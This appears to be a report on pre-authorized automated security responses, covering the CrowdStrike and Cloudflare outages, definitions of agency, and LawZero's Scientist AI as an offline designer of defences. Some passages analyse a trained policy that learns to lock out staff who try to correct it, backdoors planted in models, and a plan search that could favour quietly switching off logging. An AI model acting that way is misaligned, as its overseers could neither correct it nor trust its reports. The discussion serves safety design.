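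It helps to involve people outside the security team, because the security team gets the blame for a theft, while the sales department suffers if a false alarm takes down the order system. The security team alone will probably estimate *C* too low, and the sales department alone may never approve anything. Nelson and colleagues recommend that decisions about incidents take account of operational, safety, privacy and reputational risks as well as cybersecurity.

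An organisation that applied the four tests might end up with tiers like these:

| Tier | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Quarantine a file, end a session, isolate an ordinary laptop for an hour | The head of security approves the rule once and reviews it regularly |
| Automatic unless somebody objects | Disable an administrator's account after 15 minutes without an answer | The head of IT approves the rule, and the manager on duty can stop it each time |
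| Prepared, but a person decides | Isolate the production database | The database's owner agrees the criteria beforehand, and the manager on duty decides |
| Never prepared as a single command | Wipe and rebuild a critical server | Senior leaders decide during the incident |

Preparation still helps in the third tier. Nelson and colleagues point out that people may choose containment actions more easily and quickly if the organisation already has criteria and procedures. Someone who only has to check three conditions and press a button may need five minutes, while an unprepared person would need an hour.

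Approvals also go out of date. If an ordinary laptop becomes the machine that runs the payroll, the $500 estimate is wrong even though nobody has changed the rule. Scarfone and Mell advise administrators to periodically review thresholds, alert settings and lists of trusted or blocked addresses.

### When the protection itself causes the outage

The calculations so far treat each alarm separately, but a faulty rule can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Isolating every laptop in a company on the same morning costs far more than $500 per laptop, because colleagues can't cover for one another. The company can limit this with a cap, such as having the software stop after ten isolations in an hour and call a person. But real ransomware may also reach more than ten computers in an hour.

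Security companies face this problem on a much larger scale. They send new detection data to all their customers automatically, often within minutes, to keep up with attackers. Customers who install a security company's product approve its responses and, in effect, whatever the company sends later.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection data to the Windows computers that run its sensor. The data was meant to catch malicious use of named pipes, which Windows programs use to communicate with each other. According to the root-cause analysis CrowdStrike published that August, the data referred to 21 pieces of information but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier updates had the same mismatch but never used the 21st piece. The new one did, so the sensor tried to read memory it should not have touched. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the update because it wrongly assumed the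 sensor would supply all 21 pieces.

The sensor runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Withdrawing the data did not repair most of the machines, because they crashed before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the data file, often by hand.

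CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay a version behind, but neither precaution applied to detection data. If the company had sent the data to a few thousand computers first, it would almost certainly have noticed the crashes within minutes and stopped the release. It has since introduced staged releases for detection data and given customers more control over when they receive it.

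Cloudflare had two similar failures in 2025. Its bot-management system scores each visit to a website by how likely it is to come from a program, and website owners can set rules that block visits according to the score. The machine-learning model that produces the scores needs a file listing the traits to look at. Cloudflare (2025) explained that its software generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. On 18 November, a change to database permissions caused the file to include duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the program reading it could handle, and the program crashed.

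Visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours, although Cloudflare later put the duration at two hours and ten minutes. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software did not get errors, but the system gave every visit a score of zero, so their rules for blocking bots would have turned away many real visitors. The rules worked as their owners had approved them, but with wrong data. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to switch them off, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

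The cause was hard to find because Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, and only the updated parts produced faulty files. For a while the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team suspected an attack. The gradual update did nothing to contain the fault, because each file made from the database still went to the whole network at once. If each file had gone to a small part of the network first, only that part would have crashed. The rest would have used a file a few minutes old and detected bots slightly less well.

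The second failure happened on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reported that it was gradually increasing the amount of each request that its filter inspects. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for using a "killswitch" designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly, but nobody had ever used it on that type of rule. Doing so exposed a programming error that had been there for years.

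For about 25 minutes, almost every request to the sites of customers that account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned an error. A seemingly harmless change made with a tool for undoing mistakes caused the outage, not the protective change, which went out in stages. A company that relies on reversing its automatic responses therefore needs to test the reversal too.

The change affected only customers who were on the older software and used a particular set of rules. Releasing it in stages would have limited the damage only if the first stage had included some of these customers. Otherwise the engineers would have seen no errors and continued the release.

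### What staging costs

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing a repeat, explains why these changes skipped the usual checks. Cloudflare released new software first to its employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those who don't pay, and the system could automatically reverse a faulty release. Configuration changes, which alter how existing software behaves, went everywhere in seconds.

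By May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) said that most configuration changes also go out in stages, with automatic reversal if monitoring detects a problem. Automatic reversal is a pre-authorized response that does well on the four tests. The trigger is a rise in errors, the action restores a version that recently worked, a mistaken reversal only delays the change, and the team responsible for the software decides beforehand what counts as failure. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the fault caused errors as soon as the file arrived.

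Cloudflare's software now also keeps the last working version of a file if a new one is unusable. If there is no working version, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on the service. Bot detection lets traffic through, since a few hours of unwanted bots do less harm than a few hours without a website. For a login check, blocking is safer. During the November outage, Cloudflare's own login service turned away most users, but nobody got in without authentication.

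Staging delays protection against new attacks, which can matter when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability. Scarfone and Mell advise testing every update before applying it, except in emergencies, such as an active threat that the organisation cannot otherwise detect or block. That exception would not have covered the December change, because switching off the testing tool was not urgent. The delay can also be short. In December, the faulty change reached the whole network within a minute, and automated alerts led the company to declare an incident two minutes later, so a ten-minute first stage would have been long enough to notice the fault. The delay applies only to new or changed rules.

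## Is a system of fixed rules an agent?

Pre-authorized responses are appealing partly because they seem to work without an agent, a system that chooses its actions because of the outcomes they lead to. Whether they do depends on the definition of an agent, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, points out that there is no generally accepted one. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook includes "simple reflex agents", which respond to what they currently sense according to fixed rules. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) explains that a thermostat is the usual example, and a firewall would qualify too. But people who worry about autonomous AI aren't worried about thermostats, so a narrower definition is more useful here. Two candidates come from research on AI safety.

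### Three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome over another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

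*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's own overview of its proposal by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances (means of acting on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger. An intelligent system with goals but no affordances can't affect the world, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

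A rule that discards packets clearly has an affordance, and a powerful one if it sits in front of a company's whole network, but it has no intelligence. Whether it is goal-directed is less clear. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to match its data has no goal, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class has a preference. The previous section's invented rule for isolating laptops has a much stronger preference, because its 1% threshold treats a missed attack as about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

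A threshold can express a preference as a number, but the preference is the company's. The software compares the probability with that number and does nothing else to bring about the outcome the company wants. If isolation fails to stop the intruder, the rule doesn't trigger a second attempt by other means. The rule therefore has at most a trace of goal-directedness, and with no intelligence behind it, that trace doesn't pose the kind of danger that concerns Bengio and colleagues, though the rule can still cause an outage.

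### Would it change its policy?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that an engineer could in principle run as an experiment. A system is an agent if it would change its policy (its complete set of responses to what it observes) when its actions began to affect the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

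0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that has played enough rounds to notice will start going left. The mouse is an agent because the reason for its choice was the cheese, and it changes its choice when that reason points the other way.

A thermostat fails the test because it would not change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Fail2ban fails for the same reason. If a network change lets traffic reach the server without passing through the firewall, bans no longer have any effect, but Fail2ban still orders a ten-minute ban after five failures.

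Fail2ban follows the same policy when it treats an address differently after the fifth failure, and when it gives repeat offenders longer bans, as it can be set to do, although both can look like adaptation. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that any policy counts as adaptive if every change in output counts as adaptation, and as fixed if the same history always produces the same action. Kenton and colleagues' test avoids this ambiguity for simple programs because it requires the policy itself to change in response to a change in what the actions achieve.

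### Five cases

The table applies both accounts to five defences. The ratings are judgements, since neither account comes with a scale for security software.

| Defence | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Does the running system change its own policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS drop rule | None | Discard matching packets | At most a trace | No |
| Fail2ban | Counts failures | Refuse an address for a time | At most a trace | No |
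| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Possibly high, within its task | Whatever its designers connected | Yes, from training | Usually not |
| Playbook in which a language model picks the next step | Broad | The actions on its list | Yes, from training and instructions | In effect, yes |
| Rules that a program rewrites every night from their results | None by day, more at night | Those of an IPS, plus writing rules | Yes, in the rewriting program | Not by day, but overnight |

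The two accounts agree about the drop rule and Fail2ban but differ on the frozen policy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Once the training stops and the policy is frozen, Kenton and colleagues say that in general it isn't an agent, because it no longer adapts if its actions start to have different effects. Under the three pillars, the same policy has goal-directedness, since the training shaped it to favour some outcomes over others.

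For security purposes, the more cautious answer seems better. Suppose the training score rewarded keeping infected machines isolated, and the simulation included staff who reconnected them too early. The policy could have learned to lock those staff out. It would then resist correction by people even after it was frozen, without having to adapt to anything new. A frozen policy can also have a memory of recent events, and if some defences failed during training, it may have learned to switch methods when one doesn't work.

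A language model is harder to classify than it looks. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that such a model is also a fixed function while it runs. But it can take in new information about what its actions do. If the alert includes a note that the "isolate" command now wipes the disk, the model will probably choose a different step, whereas Fail2ban has no input for such a note. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn Kenton and colleagues' test into a scale. They say that a language model adapts to its context without changing its internal parameters, and they rate a thermostat as having no adaptation.

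Whether the nightly rules count as an agent depends on what the program that rewrites them learns from. If it adds a rule for each newly reported malicious address, it is doing little more than copying a list. If it instead keeps whichever rules led to fewer alerts the next day, it is choosing by results, and it will learn to delete the rule that raises the most alerts. Fornasiere and colleagues want to rule out this kind of feedback when training the Scientist AI. Their requirement, which they call consequence invariance, is that training never depends on the effects of the system's answers.

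### Where the agency goes

Kenton and colleagues also point out that a thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore passes the test, and Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

After the theft, staff at the law firm described earlier could add a firewall rule for Google Drive, so the firm adapts even though the firewall doesn't adapt on its own. Pre-authorized responses therefore leave the agency with people, who can lose their jobs over a bad decision.

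When a training process creates the rules, the agency behind them lies in that process rather than in people. This is more worrying because the process optimizes a score that may not match what people meant. For example, a score that penalizes infected computers but ignores interrupted work will favour isolating every computer. People can still reject the resulting rules before using them, but only if they can tell what the rules will do.

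Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further and argue that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's choices, including where to draw the boundary around it. On this view, the answer to this section's question could be no for the firewall and yes for the firewall plus the firm. The question is still useful because the purpose of approving responses in advance suggests a boundary. People decide at the moment of approval, so the boundary should enclose whatever runs between one approval and the next. If that part contains an agent, it can do things that nobody approved.

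### What a frozen policy can hide

A policy that never changes can still carry out its designer's plan. A dishonest designer could train a defence to ignore one particular intruder, and freezing the defence would preserve the flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier. The backdoor is a secret kind of input that changes the model's answer, and someone who can only try inputs and look at the outputs cannot find it. For some types of model, it stays hidden even from a customer who can examine all the model's internal numbers and its training data. The proof concerns classifiers, but a learned defence also turns observations into outputs, so its buyers have the same reason to worry.

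Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but the wrong behaviour in use. This can happen without anyone being dishonest.

The standard reply, which Foster makes, is that people can inspect a fixed policy before they use it. Its response to each situation is set in advance, so people can test those responses, whereas they can test a system that makes up its policy as it goes only as a generator of policies. The backdoor result shows a limit to this reply, because a frozen neural network also has set responses, but nobody may be able to read them from the network.

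Testing alone won't make up for that. A policy that depends on 10 yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible situations, which a team can check in an afternoon. With 60 conditions there are about 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than 36,000 years. Tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by only one of them.

A short rule is different because a reviewer can check it by reading it, without trying every input. If an insider exempts their own address from a blocking rule, the reviewer can see the address in the text. A one-line rule also has little room for a multi-stage plan. This argument gets weaker as the rules multiply, since a reviewer may understand each of 5,000 rules and still miss that one of them cancels another. Reading the rules also doesn't reveal faults in the software that runs them, such as the mismatch behind CrowdStrike's outage.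 So the reply is convincing for the drop rule and for Fail2ban, fairly good for a large, well-maintained rule set, and poor for a learned policy.

### When a playbook stops being a fixed response

These cases suggest that a playbook is a fixed response if the people who approve it can list every action it may take and the condition for each, and if only a person can change that list. The invented playbook for a stolen account meets this criterion even though a manager makes one of the decisions, because both possible answers lead to steps on the list.

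A playbook can contain a language model and still not be an AI agent. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for investigating security alerts, includes a "Golden Workflow" that runs a fixed sequence of expert-written queries and then calls a language model once to write the report. The benchmark also includes five AI agents that choose every query. The workflow's model has no influence over the steps, so its errors can affect only the report.

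The boundary between fixed rules and an agent is harder to see when a language model's answer determines what happens next. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes "hybrid" playbooks at Microsoft's cloud-networking division, where a language model only interprets or classifies, and every action has a fixed format that software checks. Malik says the model decides how to understand the incident, not what to do. But if the label "stolen account" always leads to disabling the account, the model chooses the action by choosing the label.

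The team can use Kenton and colleagues' test to check whether the model picks labels for their effects. They can give the model the same evidence under two versions of the playbook, one in which "stolen account" disables the account and one in which it only sends an email. If the labels change by more than they normally vary between runs, the model is choosing by outcome and the playbook contains an agent. Otherwise, the model is working as a trigger. People can't read such a trigger the way they can read a Suricata rule, so they have to measure its false positives in a trial. It also makes sense not to show the model the rest of the playbook.

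*AgentSOC* (2026) describes software that has a set of actions, including ending a session, restricting privileges and requiring a second login factor, and combines them to suit the situation instead of following a template. Analysts review the plans with a high projected impact, and the others run automatically. Five actions allow 780 different sequences of up to four steps. People could approve each action, and perhaps even every sequence, but nobody could write down beforehand when the software will choose each one. The software is therefore an agent, even though its list of actions is short. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents with limited actions might be operated safely, but the organisation is still trusting the agent's judgement within those limits.

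When a program rewrites the rules, the answer depends on whether a person approves each new version. Malik's system turns solutions found by an AI agent into playbooks that run without a language model, but only after at least 50 successful hybrid runs and a person's review of the final logic. Over eight months, these playbooks went from handling no incidents to handling about 45% of them. These are Malik's own figures from one organisation, and the incidents were network faults, not attacks. Still, they suggest that an agent can help write fixed responses that then run without it.

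The same system can also switch from a fixed playbook back to a version with a language model. It did so automatically when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and the playbook could no longer read it. This is convenient for network faults, but in cyber defence an intruder might be able to make the playbook fail on purpose and so decide when the language model takes over. Whoever approves a playbook therefore also has to approve what replaces it when it fails. If the replacement chooses its own steps, the response is fixed only while the playbook works.

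## Could a predictor without goals design the responses offline?

An AI agent helped write the playbooks in Malik's system at Microsoft, and they then ran without it. But an agent that writes a defence can also build into it goals it acquired in training. A program that only estimates probabilities might be a safer author, if it can do the job. The most developed proposal for such a program is the Scientist AI, whose safety case LawZero published in July 2026. Nobody has built a finished version. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so for now we can judge whether it could design security responses only from the proposed design.

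### What LawZero proposes

The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model's probabilities are for which word comes next, so it might give a high probability to the sentence "this rule will stop the intruder" just because security companies often write such sentences.

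LawZero would first sort the Predictor's training data, a step it calls contextualization, so that the Predictor learns what is true and not just how people word things. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would go in as facts. Everything else would go in as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the Flat Earth Society as an example. The data would record that the society made a claim in 2025 about the Earth's motion, and the Predictor would have to estimate from the rest of the data how likely the claim is to be true. A vendor's claim that its software contains threats in four minutes would be recorded the same way.

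Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and one is hard to write. For example, a server log with no sign-ins after midnight looks like a direct measurement, but an intruder who controls the server can delete entries. It would be safer to record that the log showed no sign-ins, not that none occurred. But if the software treated every log that way, the Predictor would have few facts left to learn from.

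In mathematical terms, the Predictor approximates

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question, and *D*ₙ is the sorted dataset of *n* records. *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, which favours simpler explanations of the world. *P*ₙ is the posterior, those probabilities updated on the data. Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible, so the trained Predictor, *Q*, approximates it.

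Training must also satisfy consequence invariance, which means it never rewards an answer for its effects. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A program rewarded for correct forecasts of network outages could recommend a fragile rule and then forecast the outage that the rule causes.

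Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers to choose between saved versions of the Predictor by comparing the results of their answers in use. A company therefore couldn't keep a version because it had produced the best defences last quarter, but it could add that quarter's incidents to the data as ordinary records and train a new Predictor on the larger set.

Around the Predictor sits the Scaffold, ordinary code that sends it questions and decides what to do with the answers. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some harm *H*, which people have defined, would be if the answer went out and if it didn't. It withholds the answer when

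logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit *p* means ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and α is a threshold that people set. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and it puts the chance that telling the user so would lead to harm at 30%. The Scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer had been 1%, releasing it would have raised the logit by about 3.7. A rise from 30% to 31% would add only about 0.05, so the Scaffold would probably release an answer that hardly changes the risk, even when the risk is high.

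Withholding an answer is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that other situations need a separate analysis. An intrusion in progress is one of those situations, because doing nothing lets the intruder continue. The problem is much smaller when the Predictor works offline. If the Scaffold withholds an estimate while no attack is under way, the existing rules keep running and the security team can look into the question the next day.

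### A design procedure

The procedure below is this report's own combination of these parts. LawZero has not published a system that designs security responses this way, although it does describe the Scientist AI as a generator of ideas checked by a neutral estimator.

1. People describe the attacks they want to prepare for, list the actions that software may take, and put a price on each kind of damage.
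2. A simple program combines triggers, actions and time limits into a list of candidate responses.
3. For each candidate, the Predictor estimates the chance that it would contain the attack and the chance that it would do damage when there is no attack.
4. Plain code turns the estimates into a score, using a formula that people wrote, and ranks the candidates.
5. People read the best few, run them for a while without letting them act, and approve one or none.
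6. An IPS or SOAR product runs the approved response, with no connection to the Predictor.

Combining three triggers, four actions and three time limits gives 36 candidate responses, few enough for a team to read them all. A language model could suggest more inventive ones, but its training may have given it goals, so the reviewers would have to read its list with that possibility in mind.

The Predictor needs statements that will turn out true or false, and "this rule works" is too vague. A usable statement would be "If the firm has installed the rule, an intruder who takes over an employee's computer through a remote-help session will copy fewer than 100 files out of the network."

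When asked what would happen if a rule were installed, the Predictor has to suppose that somebody installs it while everything before that stays as it was. Firms often adopt strict rules after a theft, so strict rules and thefts may appear together in past records, and a Predictor that treated a strict rule as a sign of theft would underrate it. Bengio and colleagues write such a supposition as "do(...)" and require the Predictor to handle it for its own released answers. It would need to do the same for candidate rules.

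Take the law firm from the beginning and the same trigger as before, a newly downloaded file-transfer program that starts during an outside remote-control session. Suppose that an intruder is behind 2% of the cases in which it fires. The firm values a prevented theft at $100,000 and a badly disrupted working day at $1,000. If *k* is the chance of containment and *h* the chance of disrupting harmless work, the average gain each time the trigger fires is

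0.02 × *k* × $100,000 − 0.98 × *h* × $1,000.

All the estimates in the table are invented.

| Response | *k* | *h* | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the program's connection | 15% | 10% | $202 |
| End the remote session and refuse new ones for an hour | 70% | 25% | $1,155 |
| Isolate the computer until an analyst releases it | 90% | 80% | $1,016 |

Ending the session ranks first, although isolation would stop more intruders. Isolation would rank first if more than about 2.7% of the cases were real intrusions, but nobody can estimate that share to within a percentage point, so the order of the top two means little. Both are far better than blocking the one connection, as the firm's firewall did.

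The reviewers may still reject the top-ranked response. For example, the accounts department might get remote help from a software supplier throughout January, and whoever wrote the scenarios didn't know. The reviewers can then exempt that supplier and rerun the ranking.

Working offline also gives the Predictor time to do more than return a quick estimate. It can use what Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer, which proposes statements bearing on the question, then estimate how likely those statements are and average over them. For the session rule, one statement might be that the intruder can phone the employee again and get them to install a different remote-control program. A reviewer who sees that statement can ask whether the firm's phone system could also block the caller.

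### Is choosing the best plan already planning?

Step 4 ranks responses by their predicted outcomes, which is how an agent chooses. If isolation stopped working and the Predictor's data reflected that, the ranking would change. So the Predictor and the ranking code together are an agent, even if neither is one alone. Bengio and colleagues accept the general point that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic although the Predictor isn't. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise places the agency in the outer code, which receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions.

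This argument predates the Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that an advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but does not drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI safety, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that people know what makes a route good and can roughly foresee what will happen if they follow it, but a program that searches a vastly larger space of plans needs an exact standard for a good plan, and people may not be able to foresee what the chosen plan would do.

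In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a related idea, an "Oracle AI" that can only answer questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, in part because it could manipulate people through its answers. That worry applies to an oracle that has goals. Bengio and colleagues cite this line of work and explain that earlier proposals tried to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas LawZero aims to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

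If LawZero succeeds, that would largely solve the problem of the manipulative oracle. It would not address Yudkowsky's point, which concerns the search for high-scoring plans, not the motives of whatever supplies the scores. Suppose a program generated a billion free-form playbooks and ranked them by the probability that the firm reports no theft next year. Even with a perfectly honest Predictor, a playbook that quietly switches off logging could rank very high, because a firm that notices no theft reports none.

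The 36 candidates, by contrast, contain only actions that people have already allowed, and a reviewer can read each one. A candidate may be a bad idea, but it can't be an elaborate scheme that nobody understands. The danger Yudkowsky describes grows as the list gets longer and its entries less restricted, so the firm controls it mainly through steps 1 and 2. This limits how inventive the defence can be, which is a real drawback.

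Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a more practical case against tools. Branwen expects agents to win out because they don't have to wait for people, and because they learn faster by choosing which data to gather and which calculations to run. A response approved in advance avoids the wait, since the rule fires at once, but it doesn't remove the agent's advantage in learning. An AI agent facing an unfamiliar intruder can search the network for more information during the attack, while the Predictor's estimates depend on what people asked about weeks earlier. Bengio and colleagues reply that the outer code, or people, can run searches and look things up under explicit rules. That is reasonable for design work, but each round still takes reviewers' time, and a company used to approving the top candidate every week will be tempted to skip the review.

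Nothing in the mathematics prevents a company from turning this procedure into an AI agent. If the company reran the ranking every minute on live data and installed the top-ranked option automatically, an AI agent built from the same Predictor and code would be running its defences. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out such a use and do not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor. The procedure stays offline only as long as the company keeps people in step 5.

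### The best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a program lists 1,000 candidate responses, each of which would contain the attack half the time. The estimates of their effectiveness are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The largest of 1,000 such errors is usually a little over three standard deviations, so if the program picks the response with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 82%, even though the response works only half the time.

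| Candidates | Estimate for the best-looking one | Real effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 50% |

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It would affect the list of 36 too, and the winner would look about 71% effective.

Real candidates differ in quality, so searching does help. Suppose their real effectiveness also varies around 50%, with the same standard deviation of 0.1. Among 1,000 candidates, the one with the highest estimate would then be rated at about 96% but would actually work about 73% of the time. The firm would have found a much better response than the average one, but it would greatly overestimate its protection. It might then cancel other protection, such as night shifts for its analysts.

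A correct Bayesian posterior would not have this problem. In the example, half the variation in the estimates is noise, so the sensible correction is to move each estimate halfway back towards 50%. That turns 96% into 73%, the right answer. A posterior already includes such a correction. Let θ be a candidate's real effectiveness and *m* its average under the posterior given the data *D*. The code uses nothing except *D* to choose the candidate with the largest *m*, so for the chosen one

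E[θ | *D*] = *m*,

exactly as if it had been the only candidate. This holds only if the prior and the model of the data are right. A model that trusted vendors' success stories too much would correct too little.

The Predictor only approximates the posterior, and the search will find the places where the approximation is too optimistic. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare with enough computing power, but add that a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some questions. Rare mistakes matter more here than in ordinary use. If the Predictor wrongly returns 99% for one candidate in 1,000, someone who asks about a single candidate has a 0.1% chance of being misled, but someone who ranks 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one with a false 99%, and it will probably come first.

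Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins that allow for the approximation error, and abstaining where uncertainty is large. The margin has to grow with the number of candidates. In the example, subtracting 16 points from one candidate's predicted effectiveness gives a lower bound that holds 95% of the time. For the bounds on all 1,000 candidates to hold at once with the same confidence, the firm must subtract about 39 points from each. This lowers the winner's predicted 82% to 43%, which is below its real 50% but not much use for choosing.

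It helps more to test the winning response, which the firm can do by staging 20 attacks against it in a copy of part of the network. A response that works half the time would have only about a 0.6% chance of containing 16 or more of them, whereas one that works 82% of the time would typically contain about 16. Asking the Predictor again is a weaker check because it removes only the random part of the error. If the Predictor is wrong for a systematic reason, such as a gap in its data, it will be wrong again.

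Testing rules this way does not break consequence invariance. The firm may choose between rules based on their performance, as long as nobody uses the same results to choose between Predictors.

### Attackers react to the rule

The gains at the law firm depend on intruders behaving as before. Some will learn about the rule, perhaps by losing a session to it, and go straight to Google Drive next time. If half of all intruders do this, the share of real attacks among the cases that fire the trigger drops from 2% to about 1%. The gain from ending the session falls from $1,155 to roughly $450, and the gain from isolating the computer falls from $1,016 to roughly $110.

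Those figures still cover only the cases in which the trigger fires. All three responses share that trigger, so intruders who avoid it steal the files undisturbed whichever response the firm picked. The program in step 2 should therefore vary the triggers at least as much as the actions. For example, a decoy folder on the shared drive would catch some of the intruders who use Google Drive.

Bengio and colleagues deal with one form of this problem, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. They treat each released answer as an event in the world and require the number to remain correct after its release:

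*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)).

Their example is a price forecast, which should allow for how the market will move when traders see it. A security company faces a similar problem when it publishes a rule's success rate. Suppose the rule contains 90% of the intruders who don't try to avoid it and none of those who do, and the share who avoid it equals the published rate. If the company publishes 90%, the rule will contain only 9%. If it publishes 9%, only 9% of intruders will avoid the rule, and it will contain 82%. The consistent figure is about 47%, because 0.9 × (1 − 0.47) is also about 0.47. If several figures are consistent, the Scaffold chooses among them by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest risk. If none is, it releases a figure that is close to consistent.

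A law firm would never publish the forecast, though. Its intruders react to the rule itself, so the Predictor has to forecast how they will behave against a defence they haven't seen before. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past. That assumption is safe for physics and fairly safe for criminals who lose their file-transfer program, since many have turned to cloud storage before. There is much less evidence about AI agents that can try a new method every few seconds.

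An honest Predictor with little evidence should give uncertain answers. Its containment estimates for different candidates would then be close together, so the ranking would depend mostly on how much each one disrupts harmless work. The procedure would therefore favour the least disruptive response, which may be too weak. Reviewers could at least see from the estimates that this had happened.

A simple precaution is to ask the predictor about two intruders, one who knows nothing of the rule and one who has read it, and to rank the candidate rules by the worse result. The session rule would score zero against the second intruder, who would never start a new file-transfer program. The decoy folder might not do much better, since that intruder would know which folder to avoid. A limit on how much data any computer can upload in an hour would still slow the intruder down.

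Attackers could also try to influence the data, for example by posting false incident reports that praise a weak rule. Contextualization gives some protection because the reports would enter the data as claims, not facts. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial resistance to planted data, and their analysis does not cover attacks that deliberately select the training data.

### What the safety argument covers

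In the main theorem of Bengio and colleagues, a Predictor is dangerous if using it raises the risk of a serious harm above a set limit, even with the Scaffold's check on harmful answers. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones that fit the data about equally well, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share.

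They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm requires many mistakes that all point the same way. In their illustration, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and say that neither *R* nor *C* can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

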